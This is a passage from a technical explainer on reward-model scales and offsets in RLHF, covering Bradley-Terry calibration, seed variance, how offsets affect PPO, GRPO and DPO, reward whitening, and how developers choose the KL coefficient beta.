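The usual random initialization gives W a length of about 1. Hong and colleagues trained reward models from four Llama and Qwen base models, with four random seeds each, and found that the length was still within about 2% of 1 after training. But the distance between the hidden states rose steadily during a single pass over the data and varied increasingly from pair to pair.

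The head W changes so little because its gradient stays small. The size of that gradient is the probability assigned to the wrong choice multiplied by the distance between the hidden states. At the start of training, the hidden states are close together, so the gradient is small. By the time they have moved apart, the model ranks most pairs correctly, so the probability assigned to the wrong choice is usually small. The gaps widen mostly through changes in the body of the network.

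Some of this growth is necessary, because a network that starts with gaps near zero has to widen them to fit the labels. Hong and colleagues argue that the growth goes too far and that the uneven lengths of the hidden states are the main reason reward models do worse on unfamiliar responses. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds λ times the square of each training batch's average score to the loss. They describe it as a restraint on extreme scores.

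The formula doesn't quite match this description. The gradient of the penalty as written pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, in proportion to the batch's average score. In the gradient that Hong and colleagues print, the push on each score is proportional to that score, as it would be if they penalized the average of the squared scores. The penalty as written is zero for a batch with scores of 10 and −10. It restrains the offset directly but can affect the size of the gaps only indirectly, through the network's shared weights.

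To test the penalty, Hong and colleagues used a reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human annotators, so that they knew the true preferences. They trained on 51,200 examples with responses from 17 language models and tested on new prompts, on responses from four other language models, and on both together. They measured rank agreement with ArmoRM by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For one ordinary reward model, it fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the responses also came from unfamiliar models. The reward models trained with the penalty agreed best with ArmoRM in every test. A loss that widened the gaps between scores further did worse than the ordinary loss, which supports their explanation. But dividing each pair's scores by their overall size also did worse, so removing size altogether doesn't help.

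They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLOO against each kind of reward model. The average reward in their plots runs from about 1 to 3 for the ordinary reward model and from about −0.75 to 1 for the one with the penalty. These numbers don't show which policy is better, because each reward model has its own offset and scale. ArmoRM's scores, which provide a common measure, kept rising with the penalty but levelled off in the second half of training without it.

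The results with larger reward models, trained on a public preference dataset, are more mixed. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs, whose differences are subtle, from 47.8% to 55.7%. It lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed (70.0% against 70.1%). Hong and colleagues put more weight on the hard pairs because the benchmark's creators found that accuracy on them best tracks the performance of the fine-tuned policy. With a weaker penalty, the fine-tuned model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the model fine-tuned with the ordinary reward model, and its responses were about 40% shorter.

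### Pairs that look alike to the network

The distance between a pair's hidden states also affects how strongly the network learns from that pair. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show that the size of an update depends on the prediction error multiplied by this distance. The relation is exact for the head and, under a smoothness assumption, an upper bound for the body of the network. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, updates were still much larger when the hidden states were further apart.

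Their two examples are a safety pair, in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, and a coding pair, in which one solution contains a logical error. People would clearly prefer one response in each pair. But the two coding solutions are almost identical as text, so their hidden states are close together and the pair produces a weak update. Across RewardBench, a benchmark with pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between hidden states and the weakest updates.

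A small gap between two reward scores can mean that annotators would be divided or that the network barely distinguishes the responses, which matters for anyone who reads the gap as a probability. The gap can't exceed the length of W, the weight vector that maps hidden states to rewards, multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. Hong and colleagues found that this length stays near 1. If the hidden states are 0.5 apart, the gap is therefore at most about 0.5 logits, or a 62% preference probability, even if every annotator would prefer the correct solution.

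Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the pair's hidden states and multiplies it by a running average of that distance. They tested it with two small base models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy fell slightly in some other categories, including chat, where it dropped from 86.0% to 83.8% with one of the base models.

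They also tested other ways of controlling the updates or the scores. Average accuracy was 72.23% with Hong and colleagues' sum-to-zero penalty added to the ordinary loss and 72.25% without it. This test used one small base model and a different benchmark, so it doesn't contradict the gains on RM-Bench's hard pairs, but it suggests that those gains may not carry over to other settings. Label smoothing lowered average accuracy from 72.25% to 69.95% with one base model and from 75.24% to 74.39% with the other.

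Accuracy depends only on how the scores rank the responses, so multiplying every score by 10 would not change these accuracy figures or the rank agreement that Hong and colleagues report. The experiments therefore show that the size and geometry of the hidden states affect which response the reward model ranks higher, but not whether either remedy brings the score gaps closer to the true log odds.

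### The effect of which responses people compare

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences exactly, enough data will lead to the same gaps between scores whichever responses the annotators compare. If it doesn't, the gaps depend on which responses they compare. Munos and colleagues prove this for a model that fits a separate score for each response, given unlimited data.

For each response, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces the average probability of beating a response drawn from the same distribution as the training data. It need not reproduce the probability for any particular pair. If it gets some pair wrong, then fitting it on some other distribution over the same responses would produce different gaps between reward scores.

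An example that Munos and colleagues use to illustrate circular preferences also shows how large this effect can be. Three people rank three responses. The first ranks them C > A > B, the second B > C > A, and the third A > B > C. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If all three responses are equally common in the data, each wins half of its comparisons on average, so the best-fitting reward model gives them equal scores. It then predicts an even split between A and B, although two of the three people prefer A.

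Now suppose that C becomes very rare. Almost all the comparisons are then between A and B, so the fitted gap between them approaches ln 2, or 0.69 logits, which is correct for that pair. C's score falls halfway between the other two. The gap between A and B has grown from 0 to 0.69 because the mix of comparisons changed, while everyone's preferences stayed the same.

Munos and colleagues compare reward scores with Elo ratings, which also depend on the opponents a player has faced. In RLHF, a response's opponents are the responses it is compared with, and these change whenever a developer collects new comparisons from an updated policy. A reward model fitted to the new data can give a different score gap for the same two responses, even if the annotators and their standards are the same.

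### Different seeds, different scores

Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models with four random seeds, so we can see how much of a score is due to chance. Their Pythia models are old, but the loss and the head design are still common. The figures below are means and standard deviations across the four seeds.

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.114 ± 0.939 | 0.925 ± 2.386 | 4.783 ± 1.545 |
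| Highest score | 8.273 ± 0.993 | 5.961 ± 2.450 | 11.750 ± 2.203 |
| Lowest score | −5.461 ± 1.754 | −5.039 ± 2.547 | −3.016 ± 1.421 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.657 ± 0.086 | 1.361 ± 0.206 | 1.912 ± 0.078 |
| Accuracy | 0.628 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.003 | 0.689 ± 0.004 |

For the 2.8B model, the average score varies between seeds by 2.386, more than the typical spread within one seed (1.361). Yet accuracy varies by only 0.3 percentage points. The average, highest and lowest scores all vary by about the same amount, as they would if changing the seed shifted all the scores together. A score of 3 could be well above average with one seed and below average with another.

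The scores come from the validation split of the preference data, which compares summaries from a much wider range of models than the training split does. Huang and colleagues centered each reward model by setting the mean score of the human reference summaries to zero, but they don't say whether they computed these figures before or after that step. They seem to have done so before, because after centering, the 6.9B model's average of 4.783 would mean that it scored the validation summaries far above the human ones on average.

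The random initialization of the head is a likely source of these shifts. If a hidden state has length L and H dimensions, a randomly initialized head gives it a score with a standard deviation of about L/√H. Hong and colleagues' plots show lengths of about 180 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which with 2,048 dimensions gives a standard deviation of about 4 logits. Hidden states in language models tend to point in similar directions, so a given head initially assigns roughly the same score to every response. The Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to remove the part of the score that responses to the same prompt share.

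The scale varies less. The standard deviation of the scores differs between seeds by about 15% for the 2.8B model and about 5% for the others. It also differs between model sizes, from 1.36 to 1.91, although all the models learned from the same labels. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation would remove these differences, but the standard deviation reflects differences between prompts as well as differences between responses to the same prompt.

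### How well calibrated are real reward models?

A common test is to group held-out pairs by score gap and plot the reward model's accuracy in each group against the logistic curve. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the gap, as it should, but didn't match the curve. They call their models "under-calibrated" and suspect the cause is the variety of summaries in the validation data.

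The same data include ratings of the annotators' confidence, from 1 to 9. The 6.9B model agreed with the annotators on 79.5% of the pairs rated 1 and 76.5% of those rated 9, but on only 59% of those rated 4 and 58% of those rated 6. Huang and colleagues find the high accuracy at 1 puzzling, since they read a rating of 1 as very low confidence. The pattern makes sense if the ends of the scale stand for a strong preference for one summary or the other. The reward model would then be most accurate where the annotators saw the largest differences.

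A stricter test compares the gaps with the agreement among several annotators. If annotators split evenly on a pair, a calibrated reward model should give it a gap near zero. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares pairs on which annotators disagreed with pairs on which no one rejected the majority's choice. The gaps were similar in size for both kinds of pair, even when the reward models were trained on every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. A large gap from these models is therefore poor evidence that annotators agree. According to the paper, fine-tuning will then reward decisive answers to contested questions as much as decisive answers to uncontested ones.

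Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on a popular benchmark and found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. The correlation was strong but not perfect, so a developer who chooses a reward model by its accuracy will usually get a better-calibrated one, but has to measure calibration to be sure.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a different kind of reward model, which outputs a probability for each possible quality rating of a single response. The paper groups the ratings into bad, normal and good and compares the predictions with labels checked by GPT-4o and by people. The average difference between confidence and accuracy was 26.7 percentage points for the untrained base model, 10.6 for the basic version of the method and 5.2 for the best version. These figures aren't comparable with the calibration of a Bradley-Terry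 model, which concerns a choice between two responses rather than the quality of one.

The simplest correction for a Bradley-Terry model is to divide all the gaps by one number, chosen to maximize the likelihood of held-out labels. If annotators prefer the higher-scoring response in only 73% of the pairs with a gap of 2 logits, and the other gaps are too large by the same factor, dividing by 2 makes the predictions correct. The correction leaves the offsets arbitrary and can't fix errors that vary with the kind of prompt. It also holds only for annotators and responses like those in the held-out data. A developer who wants to keep converting gaps to probabilities during fine-tuning therefore needs new labels on the policy's current responses.

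## When does the offset change the fine-tuned model?

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. It can still change the fine-tuned model, because training only approximates the optimum and RLHF code combines the learned scores with other numbers. The change comes mainly from PPO's value function, fixed scores for unfinished responses, and constants that apply to every token.

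### Why a constant for each prompt cancels

In the formula for the optimal policy, replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x). The weight on each response becomes

π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) + c(x)) / beta) = exp(c(x) / beta) · π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / beta).

Adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by exp(c(x) / beta). It multiplies Z(x), the sum of the weights, by the same factor, so dividing by Z(x) cancels the factor.

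The same holds for suboptimal policies. Any policy's response probabilities for a prompt sum to one, so the constant raises every policy's expected reward by the same amount, the average of c(x) over the prompts. The fine-tuning objective therefore ranks all policies as before, even if beta is zero. This requires that every response to a prompt receives that prompt's constant exactly once, and that the policy doesn't influence which prompts it gets.

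In practice, developers estimate the direction of improvement from samples, and the constant adds noise to that estimate. The simplest method multiplies the score of each sampled response by the gradient of its log probability. In the email example, the policy writes summary A with probability 0.25, and the scores are 2.3 and 1.2. Leaving out the KL penalty, a sample of A pushes the log odds of A up by 2.3 × 0.75, or 1.73, and a sample of B pushes them down by 1.2 × 0.25, or 0.30. The average push is 0.21 upward. If both scores rise by 10, the average stays the same, but a sample of A now pushes the log odds up by 9.23 and a sample of B pushes them down by 2.80. The developer would need about 35 times as many samples to estimate the average as precisely.

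### PPO and the value function

PPO reduces this noise by subtracting the value function's prediction from the reward. This removes the prompt's offset from the advantage, but only once the value function has learned the offset. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call an algorithm invariant if two reward models that differ only by an offset for each prompt lead to identical updates on the same batch. They prove that DPO is invariant, even when a reward model labels fresh samples, but that PPO is not if the value function starts from the same parameters in both cases.

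PPO usually calculates a token's advantage by adding up the value function's one-step prediction errors from that token onwards, multiplying the weight by λγ for each further step, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, so an offset c that the value function has not learned changes only the last error. The advantage of a token j places before the end therefore changes by (λγ)^j · c. With Huang and colleagues' settings (λ = 0.95 and γ = 1), an offset of 3 adds 3 to the advantage of the last token, 1.8 to that of a token ten places earlier and 0.23 to that of a token fifty places earlier.

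An offset that the value function has not yet learned can bias the length of responses as well as add noise. If the offset c is positive and λ is below 1, a token that ends the response is credited with the full c, while a token that continues it is credited with only a fraction of c. The updates then favour short responses until the value function learns the offset. A negative offset favours long ones. PPO implementations often subtract the batch's average advantage too, but this removes only the part of the error that all tokens share.

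How long the bias lasts depends on the offset. Huang and colleagues clip the value function's loss so that moving a prediction by more than 0.2 in one batch does not reduce the loss further. A value function that started 5 too low would need about 25 batches to catch up, a small part of a run of about 1,950. Offsets that vary from prompt to prompt are harder to learn, because the value function has to predict each one from the prompt's text, and each prompt comes up only eight or nine times in the run.

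Initializing the value function with the reward model's parameters can keep the offset from changing the fine-tuned model. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this initialization, as did Huang and colleagues. Adding a constant to the bias of the reward model's last layer then raises the final score and all of the value function's predictions by the same amount. With a discount factor of 1, the prediction errors and updates stay the same. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the value function has the same starting point for both reward models.

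A value function copied from the reward model inherits offsets that vary between prompts less reliably. The reward model is trained to give a score only at the end token, the special token that closes a response, so its outputs at earlier tokens aren't trained directly. Huang and colleagues found that these earlier outputs were almost always negative. In one of their examples, most of the outputs shown for earlier tokens lie between −7 and −2, while the score at the end token is 0.65. A value function copied from this reward model therefore starts with large errors whatever the offset.

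#### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to remove the value function. Their algorithm, P3O, samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy in proportion to

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) · ∇[log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x)] / 2,

with corrections for samples from a slightly older policy and a clipping rule like PPO's. The offset cancels from the first bracket.

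Without those additions, this is RLOO with two samples per prompt. The cancellation also works for larger groups. If each of the k scores in a group rises by c, so does the group's mean, and

(r_i + c) − (mean + c) = r_i − mean.

The same is true of RLOO's average over the other responses. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either.

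The mean has to come from responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example, the two email summaries scored 2.3 and 1.2, and the two poems scored 0.4 and −1.8. The mean of all four is 0.525, so subtracting it gives both summaries a positive advantage and both poems a negative one. An update on this batch would make the better poem less likely, although 90% of annotators prefer it to the other poem.

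In Wu and colleagues' experiments on summarization and question answering, P3O achieved a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence. On question answering, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the offset, because P3O also updates on whole responses instead of single tokens and needs no value function. Adding different constants to one reward model and running PPO on each version would test the offset's effect more directly.

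### Fixed numbers among learned scores

Huang and colleagues' PPO code samples 53 tokens for every summary and cuts the text at the first end token. If there isn't one, the reward model's score isn't meaningful, so the code assigns −1 instead. They suspect that OpenAI's original code did the same. The rule is meant to teach the policy to finish its summaries within the limit.

The offset determines whether a fixed score of −1 for unfinished summaries discourages them. If finished summaries typically score 5, an unfinished one scores 6 logits lower. If they typically score −3, an unfinished one scores 2 logits higher. Here the offset changes even the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference policy's odds of an unfinished summary against a finished one by exp((−1 − r) / beta), where r is the finished summary's score. At Huang and colleagues' beta of 0.05, a finished score of −3 means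 the odds of an unfinished summary are multiplied by e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷.

Scores below −1 occur in practice. The table shows the scores that Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave to summaries of two Reddit posts. The first post, whose writer has feelings for a friend, is the one from the previous section. In the second, a mother's loud television wakes the writer.

| | Feelings for a friend | Loud television |
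|---|---|---|
| Summary from the imitation-trained model | −3.42 | −3.99 |
| Human reference summary | −1.66 | 1.34 |
| Summary from the PPO model | 2.87 | 1.33 |
| Any unfinished summary, under the rule | −1 | −1 |

Fine-tuning starts from the imitation-trained model. For these two posts, an unfinished text would earn 2.4 and 3.0 logits more than that model's finished summary. Yet Huang and colleagues report that their final models always learned to end their summaries. This is probably because the imitation-trained model already ended most of its summaries, so the policy rarely received the bonus, and because PPO soon raised typical scores above −1. The reward model used in training may also have scored these summaries differently, since the policies in the examples were smaller, with 1 billion parameters.

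The problem arises because −1 replaces the score. If the developer instead subtracts a penalty from the score, for example for a missing heading, the offset doesn't affect the gap between two responses, which depends only on the penalty and the difference between their scores. Unfinished responses have no usable score, so a developer could assign them the lowest score among finished responses to the same prompt, minus a margin.

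### Constants that grow with the length of the response

Adding a constant b to the reward for every token, rather than once per response, gives a response with T tokens an extra b · T. This amount does not cancel between responses of different lengths. At the optimum, each additional token multiplies a response's odds by exp(b / beta), which favors longer responses if b is positive and shorter ones if b is negative.

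With discounting, even an offset added only once per response can reward or penalize length. If the discount factor is 0.99, an offset of 5 adds 3.34 to the discounted return of a response scored after 40 steps, but 3.03 to that of a response scored after 50. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* avoids this by setting the discount factor to 1.

#### How whitening creates a constant for each token

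Some PPO code whitens the rewards of all the tokens in a batch. One version, which Huang and colleagues describe as optional, subtracts the batch mean m, divides by the standard deviation s and then adds the mean back. A token's reward v becomes

(v − m) / s + m = v / s + m · (1 − 1/s).

Dividing by s rescales the score and the KL penalty together, so the balance between them doesn't change. The second term is a new constant that every token receives, and it equals zero only if m is 0 or s is 1.

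The sign of the constant depends on the offset. Most tokens receive only a small KL penalty as their reward, and the last token also receives the score, so s is usually below 1 and the constant has the opposite sign to m. The table compares average scores of 2 and −3 for 50-token summaries, with a score standard deviation of 1.6 and a total KL penalty of 0.5 spread evenly over each summary.

| | Average score 2 | Average score −3 |
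|---|---|---|
| Mean reward per token (m) | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Standard deviation (s) | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Constant for each token after whitening | −0.053 | +0.077 |
| Effect of 20 extra tokens, in logits of the original score | −0.38 | +0.73 |

The two columns could describe the same reward model with two different offsets. Whitening penalizes long summaries under one offset and rewards them under the other. At a beta of 0.05, even the smaller effect cuts the optimal policy's odds of a summary with 20 extra tokens by a factor of about 2,000.

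This kind of whitening is arguably redundant. It multiplies every reward by one number and adds another, so the value function can learn to adjust its predictions in the same way. The advantages then change only by a factor of 1/s, which PPO removes when it whitens them.

This argument is right about the factor, but it holds for the constant only if all responses have the same length. From any token onwards, the constant adds b times the number of remaining tokens to the total, and the value function can predict only an average of that number. If the policy can either stop now or write 20 more tokens, the constant makes the totals for these two choices differ by 20b, and no single prediction made before the choice can remove that difference.

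Kim and colleagues' result on potential shaping leads to the same conclusion. With a discount factor of 1, adding a constant reward b for each token counts as potential shaping only if the potential equals −b times the number of tokens remaining, and the text so far doesn't determine that number.

Huang and colleagues trained models with and without this whitening. The models trained with it wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred these to the human references less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two kinds of model did about equally well, so the lower preference rate seems to come from their shorter length.

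A negative constant for each token would explain the shorter summaries. The PPO summaries that Huang and colleagues print mostly have positive scores, and whitening should penalize length when scores are positive. This explanation is an inference, because they report the effect without a cause and don't give the batch means and standard deviations needed to check it. A developer could test it by shifting the reward model so that typical scores are near 3 in one run and near −3 in another, with whitening in both. If the explanation is right, the summaries should get shorter in the first run and longer in the second.

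### Choosing the zero

The most common convention is to center the scores on human-written responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted the reward model's outputs after training so that the reference summaries in its dataset had a mean score of 0. Huang and colleagues did this by changing the bias of the last layer. A fixed score of −1 for unfinished summaries then means roughly one logit below the average human summary.

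Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, centered their reward model in the same way but doubted that it mattered much. They write that centering makes rewards slightly easier to compare across runs and probably helps the optimization, "if at all". They also initialized the value function from the reward model. If they did so after centering, their doubt was justified, because the shift would not have changed PPO's updates, apart from any steps that involve fixed numbers.

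A single shift for the whole dataset can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. In the table of Reddit summaries, the human summary scores −1.66 for one post and 1.34 for the other. An unfinished summary with a score of −1 is therefore 0.66 logits above the human summary for the first post and 2.34 below it for the second.

Subtracting the reference response's score for each prompt removes the offset exactly. Each score then becomes the predicted log odds that annotators prefer the response to that reference. The PPO model's summary of the second post has a raw score of 1.33, which looks good, but subtraction reduces it to almost 0, so the reward model scores it about the same as the human summary. This method requires a reference response for every prompt, and any error in the reference's score shifts all the other scores for that prompt.

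#### A centering term in the loss

Developers can also center the scores while they train the reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed centering because they combined the scores of five reward models, in the hope that the models would not all make the same mistakes. Taking the minimum or median score requires centering, but averaging does not, because the models' offsets combine into one offset for each prompt.

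Suppose we combine two reward models by taking the lower of their scores for each response. The first model gives responses A and B scores of 5 and 4, and the second gives them −1 and 2. The minimum is −1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the minimum is now 5 for A and 4 for B, so A wins. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the models' scores from their mean, another cautious rule that depends on the offsets in the same way.

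They therefore penalize

η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²,

where η is a small positive weight. (Their formula adds this term to a quantity that training maximizes, which would push the sum away from zero. Their stated aim requires subtracting it.) At least one open-source training library offers a centering term as an option, with a suggested weight of 0.01.

For a prompt with a single labelled pair, the penalty selects one of the equally likely solutions, so it doesn't worsen the fit. The two email summaries, with a gap of 1.1, would score 0.55 and −0.55. If a prompt has three or more responses and annotators compare all the pairs, the two scores in each pair can't sum to zero for every pair unless all the scores are equal, so the penalty also narrows the gaps slightly. It acts on each pair separately, whereas Hong and colleagues' batch-wise penalty lets a high offset for one prompt balance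 a low offset for another.

The resulting zero is the midpoint of the labelled pair, whether the responses in it are good or bad. Two excellent poems and two poor summaries would both have an average score of 0. On new prompts, no labelled pair fixes the midpoint, so the zero depends on how well the network generalizes, and the reward models in an ensemble may again have different offsets.

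## How does the reward scale set the strength of KL regularization?

A larger reward scale weakens KL regularization. The optimal policy depends on the scores only through r/beta, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. The labelling temperature also affects the scale, because the fitted score is the underlying utility u divided by the temperature t, plus an offset. Noisier annotators produce smaller score gaps, so the same beta keeps the policy closer to the reference.

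### Trading scale against beta

Suppose a developer multiplies every score by a positive factor a and also multiplies beta by a. The fine-tuning objective becomes

a · expected r(x, y) − a · beta · KL = a · (expected r(x, y) − beta · KL).

Multiplying both the reward scores r and the KL coefficient beta by a positive constant a multiplies every policy's value by a, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying only the scores by a has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing beta by a. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* by writing the objective as expected r/beta minus the KL divergence.

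Substituting u/t plus an offset for r gives, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the policy,

(1/t) · (expected u(x, y) − beta · t · KL).

If we express the reward in utility, the effective KL coefficient is beta · t. Beta is in logits per nat and t is in utility per logit, so their product is the utility that offsets one nat of divergence.

The careful and the hurried annotator from the first section value the two summaries identically, with a utility gap of 1, but their temperatures are 0.5 and 2. At a beta of 0.1, the effective coefficient is 0.05 for a reward model trained on the careful annotator's labels and 0.2 for one trained on the hurried annotator's. At the optimum, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the better summary by e²⁰ (about 490 million) in the first case and by e⁵ (about 150) in the second.

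The next table shows the same effect when 75% of annotators prefer summary A to summary B and the reference policy gives both equal probability. The fine-tuned policy's odds of A against B are then 3 to the power 1/beta. Doubling the labelling temperature halves the reward gap between A and B from 1.10 to 0.55 logits.

| Beta | Policy's odds of A, original temperature | Policy's odds of A, doubled temperature |
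|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 243 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 billion | 59,049 |

With the noisier labels, the developer has to halve beta from 0.1 to 0.05 to recover the original policy. Conversely, if clearer instructions halve the annotators' temperature, the regularization becomes half as strong even though the fine-tuning code hasn't changed. Extra passes over the preference data can also weaken it, since they tend to widen the reward gaps.

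How much caution noisy labels call for, and so how strong the regularization should be, depends on how precisely the labels determine the utility gap. That precision depends on the number of labels as well as their noise, but collecting more labels doesn't offset the effect of noise on the regularization. With a million of the hurried annotator's labels on one pair, the estimate of the utility gap would be nearly exact, yet the fitted gap would still be a quarter of the one from the careful annotator's labels, and the regularization four times as strong.

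### DPO's beta

DPO has no separate reward model, but its beta trades off against the labelling temperature in the same way. The loss on a pair is lowest when the gap between the policy's implied scores equals the annotators' log odds:

beta · (log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]) = (u(x, A) − u(x, B)) / t.

Dividing the reward difference by beta gives the change in the policy's log odds, which again depends on beta · t. For the pair with a 75% preference, a beta of 0.1 gives a change of 1.10 / 0.1, or 11 nats, which raises the odds from 1 to 59,049. Doubling the temperature reduces the change to 5.5 nats and the final odds to 243.

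Almost all of the 11 nats come from response B. A's probability can only rise from 0.5 to nearly 1, which adds 0.7 nats to its log-probability, so B's log-probability has to fall by about 10.3 nats.

A developer who uses DPO has no scores to inspect or rescale, and can adjust only beta and the length of training. If all the labels on a pair agree, the implied reward gap depends on when training stops, as it does for a reward model. Dividing that gap by beta gives the change in the policy's log odds, so an implied gap of 3 logits at a beta of 0.1 means that the log odds have moved by 30 nats.

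### Is there a natural value of beta?

The best candidate for beta is 1. If the scores are in logits, the optimal policy's odds between two responses are then the reference policy's odds multiplied by the annotators' odds. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy produces them in the proportions in which annotators prefer them.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model should give answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. For example, a restaurant chain choosing between a new vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always gives the majority's answer would not show the split. Without regularization, the optimal policy gives only the majority's answer, even if the majority is just 51%. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often,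 the optimal policy gives the majority's answer more than 99% of the time whenever the majority is above 70%.

Real reference policies rarely give two responses similar probabilities. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is the reason, because each additional token lowers a text's probability. If the reference odds are 1,000 to 1 against a response that annotators prefer 3 to 1, fine-tuning with a beta of 1 only improves the odds to about 333 to 1 against.

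They therefore replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, −log π(y | x), which makes the optimal probability of each response proportional to exp(r(x, y)). The reference policy then has no influence, so nothing keeps the text fluent. An OPT-1.3B model trained this way had a perplexity above 2,300, against about 7 with the KL penalty (lower perplexity means more predictable text). They also tested a modified version that uses the entropy bonus only for responses that are likely enough under the reference policy, and the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

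The usual reply is that fine-tuning should improve on people's typical choices instead of reproducing them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes standard reward modelling as assuming that conflicting labels are noisy observations of a common truth. If that is right, most of the 25% who chose the summary without the deadline made a mistake, and a policy that matches the annotators' choices repeats it a quarter of the time. Matching also copies the annotators' temperature. A policy trained to match the hurried annotator's labels would give the better summary only 62% of the time.

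The reply is persuasive for email summaries but much less so for the restaurant. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard approach has worked well where evaluators largely agree, but that in many contexts people's views of correct behaviour differ with background and culture. A 75% preference looks the same whether the other 25% were careless or wanted something else, so the developer has to use other knowledge of the task to decide which case applies.

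Another problem with matching is that it works on strings, while people have preferences about answers. Suppose people split evenly between coffee and tea when asked to suggest a drink, and there are ten equally good ways to phrase the suggestion of coffee but only one for tea. A policy that matches every pair of strings suggests coffee ten times out of eleven. Halpern and colleagues point out that such near-duplicates are common among sampled responses.

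A beta of 1 has its special meaning only if the score gaps equal the log odds of individual choices. According to Halpern and colleagues, many deployed systems train on the majority vote rather than on individual choices. If 75% of annotators prefer A, a majority of three random annotators prefers it 84% of the time, and the fitted score gap rises from 1.10 to 1.69 logits. At a beta of 0.1, this would raise the policy's odds in the table from 59,049 to about 21 million.

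Xiao and colleagues treat beta as a correction for poorly calibrated scores, so that r/beta approximates the true reward better than r does. They are mainly concerned with overfitting, which makes the gaps between scores too large, and correcting that would require a beta above 1. But they report testing values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and dividing by either of the smaller two makes the gaps even larger.

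### How developers have chosen beta

Developers choose beta by trial runs, and most settle on a value far below 1. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they tested different values of beta for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following models, and had people rate the responses. Values of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

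If the scores are in logits, a beta of 0.02 raises the annotators' odds to the 50th power, which is far from preference matching. At the optimum, a 51% preference multiplies the policy's odds by 7.4, and a 75% preference multiplies them by about 7 × 10²³.

Even a small beta limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Any policy that beats the reference on the objective must gain at least beta · KL in expected reward, so its divergence is at most the reward gain divided by beta. For a gain of 5 logits, the limit is 250 nats at a beta of 0.02 and 50 nats at 0.1. The 250-nat limit is far above the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their style tasks, so at such small betas the learning rate and the number of training steps probably restrain the policy as well.

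Raising the KL coefficient, beta, can't fix every side effect of fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models got worse at some standard benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. In an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a beta of 2, a hundred times the default, didn't fix this, and it lowered the reward considerably. Adding a term to the objective that keeps training the model on its pretraining text worked better.

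Later choices of beta vary widely. The best values in *SuperHF* (2023) and *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (2023) were much larger than Ouyang and colleagues', while *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) stayed close to theirs. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) searched between 0.03 and 0.15 on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so their beta is set relative to the reward model's own scale.

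| Source | Beta chosen or found best | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (book summaries) | 0.02 for most runs; also 0.01 and 0.03 | Ad hoc, to reach a KL range that seemed reasonable |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.02 | Human ratings |
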